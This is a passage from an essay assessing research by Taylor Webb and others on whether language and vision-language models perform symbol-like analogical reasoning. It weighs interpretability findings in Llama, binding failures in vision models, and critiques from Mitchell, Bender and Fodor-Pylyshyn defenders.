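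Completing ABA patterns is a fair test of relational abstraction, but it is much narrower than reasoning in general. The results for letter strings and word analogies broaden the test somewhat. However, premise 3 is meant to explain successes like GPT-3's on the digit grids, which can combine several rules, and Yang's group did not trace how a model solves those grids. Their letter strings also used the ordinary alphabet. If the same heads worked poorly with a shuffled alphabet, that might explain the failures Lewis and Mitchell found, and it would link the mechanism much more strongly to the behaviour in dispute.

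It is also unclear how symbol-like the swapped representations are. The swaps change the answer, which shows that the network uses these representations, whereas researchers can often decode features that a network never uses. But in this task, the role of the last word determines the whole rule, so a swap changes both at once. The label A might only mean "copy the first word", and B "copy the second". These instructions would still be abstract, since they work for any words. However, symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense also combine into larger structures, and a choice between two instructions can't show that. Yang's group found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce "function vectors", which represent a whole task. This fits the reading that A and B are only copying instructions.

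Better evidence on this point comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Thomas McCoy, who has also written with Webb, and three colleagues. They tried to replace a network's internal representation of its input with an equation:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for an item, such as a word, and $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as "subject". The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which binds the item to its role. The sum adds these pairs, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result into the network's own format. When McCoy's group replaced the network's own representation with the output of this equation, the network's behaviour hardly changed. They found such structure in seven language models and studied one in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

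They could also move a word from one role to another. After they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one. The equation also worked for combinations of words and roles it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by symbols than the ABA swaps are, because the roles belong to a larger structure and the same word can move between them.

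In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to this whole style of research. They argue that people who look for structures inside networks mistake statistical summaries for real things, as early intelligence researchers did when they reduced many test scores to one number and treated it as something in the head. The same mathematics will extract a common factor from any data, even figures on oak trees and boat speeds. This objection is a good reason not to rely much on the similarity scores, which are such summaries. It is less persuasive against the swaps, because changing a mere summary would not predictably change a model's answers.

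Interventions can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. This objection is weaker against Li and Webb's experiments, because their method did not find symbols in every network. Networks that had learned fixed roles for words did well on ordinary prompts but had flip rates near zero. The objection is stronger against calling whatever happens in the plain network a "symbolic mechanism". That network has no separate position for each word, so the researchers had to alter its whole internal state, and the high flip rate therefore reveals little about the process.

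The three stages are good evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that Llama stitches words together haphazardly, at least on this task. A defender of approximate retrieval could reply that the model recalls ABA, a common pattern in text, and fills it with new words. That defender would be granting most of what Webb claims, because recalling a pattern without its original words already requires relational abstraction.

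Tests with random tokens don't address Bender's point about meaning, but Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to test meaning too. They described invented languages to several models without giving any sample sentences, and chose rules that conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. The models' outputs shifted toward what the rules required, and some exactly matched a difficult translation. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can follow the meaning of an instruction and not just familiar word patterns, though they don't claim human-like understanding. But "meaning" in this experiment is what a text instructs someone to do. Bender is concerned with the link between language and the outside world, which an invented language that exists only as text can't test.

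Webb's case is stronger on innate symbols. Li and Webb's networks had no machinery designed for symbols and still learned to represent a rule independently of the words. They did have some help, since even the plain network received each word in its own fixed place and handled only a few words at a time. They also needed more varied data than Webb's 2020 network, which had a built-in binding mechanism. Five images were enough for that network, while the new ones needed a vocabulary of hundreds of words to develop the abstraction quickly. Built-in structure may therefore be unnecessary but still greatly reduce the experience a network needs.

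Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) offer a different defence of the Classical view in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They criticise another neural network, but their main point also applies to Webb's work. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why there are no minds that understand "John saw Mary" but not "Mary saw John". They did not deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that a list of every sentence in a tiny language would cover both sentences, but it would not explain why every speaker has the complete list.

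Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks were similarly lopsided and could handle a word in its usual role but not in the other. Learning can therefore produce systematic networks, but it doesn't guarantee them. Webb can argue that systematicity develops when training data is varied enough. This explanation has the advantage of predicting when systematicity will fail, but it isn't the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because they wanted an account on which systematicity could not fail.

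## How far the reasoning resembles human reasoning

A network with symbol-like processing may still not reason as people do. "Human-like" can mean that a model performs as people do, uses similar mechanisms, or acquired them in a similar way, and Webb answers differently for each. Models perform similarly to people on many analogy problems, including in which ones are difficult, but far worse on some others. Their mechanisms may be partly similar to people's, though how they relate to those in the brain is still unknown. The way they acquire their abilities is not similar at all. Webb and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were certain GPT-3 had not acquired its abilities in a human-like way.

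### Limits that Webb stated in 2023

The GPT-3 study ended by listing ways the model differed from people, including memory. GPT-3 could use the story of the general to solve the doctor's problem only while the story was in its prompt. Without it, GPT-3 went back to suggesting an injection. A person might remember the general years later, or compare several such stories and form a new concept from them. GPT-3 had no memory of particular episodes to search, and the researchers supplied the useful comparison, so the study tested only part of what people do with analogies.

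GPT-3 also struggled with physical reasoning. In one task designed for children, they have to move gumballs from one bowl to another that is out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane, a posterboard and a cardboard tube. Children who first hear a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles are more likely to copy the genie's method. GPT-3 received the same story but mostly proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense. When the researchers asked it to explain the analogy, however, it matched all the main elements of the story to the problem. They concluded that it could map the analogy but didn't understand the objects well enough to apply it. The comparison was a little unfair because the children had real objects in front of them.

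OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, while Griffiths and colleagues estimated that a human learner needs roughly 10 million to 100 million words. Webb and colleagues therefore rejected language models as models of how children develop analogical reasoning. They also rejected them as models of how the ability evolved. Human language is full of analogies, so a system that predicts it well probably has to handle them, but there is no reason to think such a system would have started making analogies without human text. In this sense, Webb and colleagues called its ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

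That description is fair, but children also grow up among people who speak in analogies, so learning from human language doesn't by itself separate models from people. The clearer differences are that models learn from far more text and that humans, as a species, created the language. Li and Webb later trained small networks on arbitrary words, without any human text, and the networks learned to represent the ABA rule, although the researchers had put the rule into the data. People may contribute more to the patterns language models learn from than to the mechanisms the models develop to process them.

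### What a human test measures in a machine

Melanie Mitchell had a more basic objection to comparing GPT-3 with students. When a machine takes an intelligence test, the result "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human", she told Heaven in 2023. A person who does well on one reasoning test usually does well on a similar one, so psychologists can treat the score as a sign of a broader ability. Nobody had shown that this holds for language models. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind likewise warned that human tests rest on assumptions that may fail for models. The computer scientist Natalie Shapira traced the use of such tests to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human.

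Mitchell thought Webb's study was well done, but said that solving the Digit Matrices is not the same as solving Raven's problems, because the digits remove the visual part. Webb and colleagues had acknowledged this difference in the paper. They answered that people made errors at similar rates on both versions, and that people's scores on verbal, visual and mathematical analogies are highly correlated. They therefore took GPT-3's success with digits as evidence that it had the core abilities behind analogy in general. Mitchell questions this inference, and a correlation among people is weak evidence about GPT-3.

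In their 2024 reply about letter strings, Webb and colleagues relied on nearly the opposite principle. They argued that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so a model could be bad at counting and good at analogy. This is reasonable, and it shows that critics can anthropomorphise too, for instance by assuming that a machine that can't count can't reason.

The reply also supports much of Mitchell's point. If a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in humans, a high score on the Digit Matrices is weak evidence of a general capacity, just as a low score on shuffled alphabets is weak evidence against one. Webb can't use correlations between human abilities to interpret GPT-3's successes and then disregard them to explain its failures. This leaves the narrower claim that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem, and that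 its success on each is evidence about that kind.

In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and recommends testing it with methods adapted from those psychologists use with babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Lucy Cheke had already made a similar suggestion to Heaven, using the example of a rat in a maze. Researchers can't assume that the rat finds its way as a person would, so they run controlled experiments to find out what information it uses.

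Webb also cites work with children and animals as a model for testing machines, so he and Mitchell largely agree about method. But Mitchell mainly warns against overestimating a machine's abilities, while Webb warns in his 2024 reply against underestimating them.

Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that researchers increasingly describe language models in human terms. They accept that these terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them may hold research back. One such term is "analogical reasoning", which is fairly safe as a description of what a puzzle requires but riskier as a description of how a model solves it.

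Evidence about mechanisms avoids some of these problems. Mitchell told Heaven that understanding these models' intelligence would require understanding how they reason. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, said he would be easier to convince if someone could work out what the models had learned. Later work traced three stages inside Llama, which is evidence of this kind. It covers few tasks, but it doesn't depend on assuming that a test measures the same thing in people and machines.

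### Seeing several objects at once

Webb's later work found that machines can have some abilities without others. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can describe complicated photographs but fail to count a handful of shapes. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues, including Webb as one of the senior authors, attributed such failures to the "binding problem". A system that represents colours and shapes separately has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. People do this by attending to objects one at a time, and when rushed they make mistakes such as reporting a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

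Campbell and colleagues gave four models a standard test of visual search. The models were always right when finding a green circle among red circles, however many red circles there were. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining colour and shape. On this task, the models were about 90% accurate with five objects and got much worse as the number grew. In a counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and then dropped sharply. People have a similar limit when they have no time to count one by one. The models also counted better when the objects had different colours and shapes, as the binding explanation predicts. Campbell and colleagues had prompted the models to describe each object before answering, so listing objects one at a time in writing did not solve the problem.

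The researchers then tested whether perceptual problems could explain failures at visual analogy. They showed a model a pair of objects and asked it to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". They presented the three pairs either in one image or in separate images, because separating the pairs reduces the risk of mixing up the objects.

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Naming all features, one image |
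|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-4v's results fit well with the explanation that poor vision causes failures at visual analogy. The model sometimes misreported the objects in a single image, and showing the pairs in separate images removed almost all its errors. Gemini, however, named every feature correctly but did little better than guessing on the analogies, even with separate images. It seems to have had trouble using the relations, so Webb's group can't attribute every failure to poor vision.

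Campbell and colleagues took the binding errors as evidence that vision-language models build their representations from reusable parts, which also helps the models handle new combinations. A model with a separate code for every combination, such as "red square" or "green circle", would have no features to mix up. On this account, the models resemble people who are in a hurry. They have the same kind of representations as people, which cause the errors, but lack the step-by-step attention that people use to avoid them when they have time.

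In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the errors inside seven open models. Suppose an image shows an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the prompt reads "There is an orange triangle and a". Some attention heads find the position of the orange triangle, others select the remaining position, and a third group retrieves the colour and shape of the object there. The position works like a variable because it can stand for whatever object occupies it.

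To test this, the researchers used realistic images of two animals and replaced the internal code for one animal's position with the code for the other's. The models then gave the colour expected for the new position more than 79% of the time, for all seven models and all three types of head. These figures come from the settings that worked best, so they show that the codes can control the answer but may overstate how reliably they do.

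Weak position codes also explain some of the binding errors. Assouel, Campbell and Webb's preprint *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) tests one model, Qwen2-VL, on images of 16 objects. The model described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had varied colours and shapes, but only 59% when they shared more features. Replacing the position code in the harder images with an average code from the easier ones raised accuracy to 70%, making up about half of the difference.

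Assouel and colleagues note that their position codes resemble a mechanism proposed for humans by Pylyshyn, who had joined Fodor in arguing that connectionist networks were inadequate. Pylyshyn proposed that people keep track of objects with visual pointers that contain no information about what the objects look like. But Assouel and colleagues didn't compare the models with brain data, and the models' designers had built in information about position. The researchers leave open how much this design contributed, so these mechanisms are a less clear case of emergence than the ones in Llama.

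Work from 2026 still treats binding as a weakness. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites tests published between 2023 and 2025 and says that artificial vision models are markedly worse at binding than the brain. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues write in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) that the mechanisms behind such failures remain poorly understood.

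### Adding structure for planning

In 2023, Webb and colleagues noted that people, whose computing power is limited, tend to break hard problems into simpler ones. Dividing an image into three partly breaks up the problem for a vision-language model. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), which Webb co-wrote, takes a similar approach to planning. Its system produces a plan by combining several GPT-4 modules, with prompts written for each task.

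In four difficult domains, the system planned better than GPT-4 did with other methods, including reasoning in writing, debate between several copies of the model, and exploring several lines of reasoning before choosing one. Webb and his co-authors point out close parallels between the system and the prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for human planning. However, they designed the system's structure themselves, so the parallels are not evidence that language models become brain-like through training. If anything, the improvement suggests that GPT-4 hadn't learned to organise long plans well enough by itself.

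### Symbols in minds and in networks

Comparisons between people and models can also change how researchers think about people. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths and colleagues use David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. Aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while its feathers, muscles and bones explain how it does so. Similarly, a "computational-level" account of a mind describes the problem it solves and the ideal solution. An "algorithmic-level" account describes the process and representations the mind uses to approximate that solution. The rules of logic, for example, might describe which conclusions a good reasoner should reach without describing what happens in the reasoner's head.

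People can combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard and learn rules from a few examples. For decades, researchers treated these abilities as evidence that human thought is itself a symbolic process. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now have similar abilities, so the abilities no longer show that human minds use symbols at the algorithmic level. For instance, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data.

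Symbols still matter at the computational level. Grammar, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and networks develop symbolic abilities when they train on data from such systems. Griffiths and colleagues say they don't think networks match people in coherence, truthfulness or the biases that guide learning.

Yang and colleagues found symbol-like mechanisms in Llama and took them as support for the older view that abstract reasoning needs symbol processing. Webb was a co-author of this work, and within a year of it he also co-wrote a paper that weakens the case for symbols in the mind.

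Strictly speaking, the papers are consistent, because Griffiths and colleagues don't deny that minds process symbols. They argue that the old evidence for this is no longer enough, and that making the case now requires either new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. They cite the Llama study as a step towards that understanding.

But stronger evidence for Webb's third premise weakens the main argument of *Whither symbols*. Networks undermine the inference from human abilities to symbols only if they have those abilities without processing symbols. If Llama processes symbols, it is not a counterexample, and the inference regains some force.

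The measurements in Llama suggest that the symbols are only approximate, which would make the conflict smaller. They would then support the importance of variables, but not the exact symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

Yang and colleagues' remark also goes beyond their evidence if it means that all reasoning needs symbols. They showed that Llama depends on these mechanisms for a few tasks, which doesn't establish that every system needs them. For example, Li and Webb's networks that had learned fixed roles for words could solve ordinary prompts without a general rule. It is more defensible to say that a network is likely to have developed something like variables if it can apply a rule to any content.

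The experiments on Llama could not show whether the same is true of people. In 2024, Webb and colleagues described the relation between the models' mechanisms and those of the human brain as a priority for future research.
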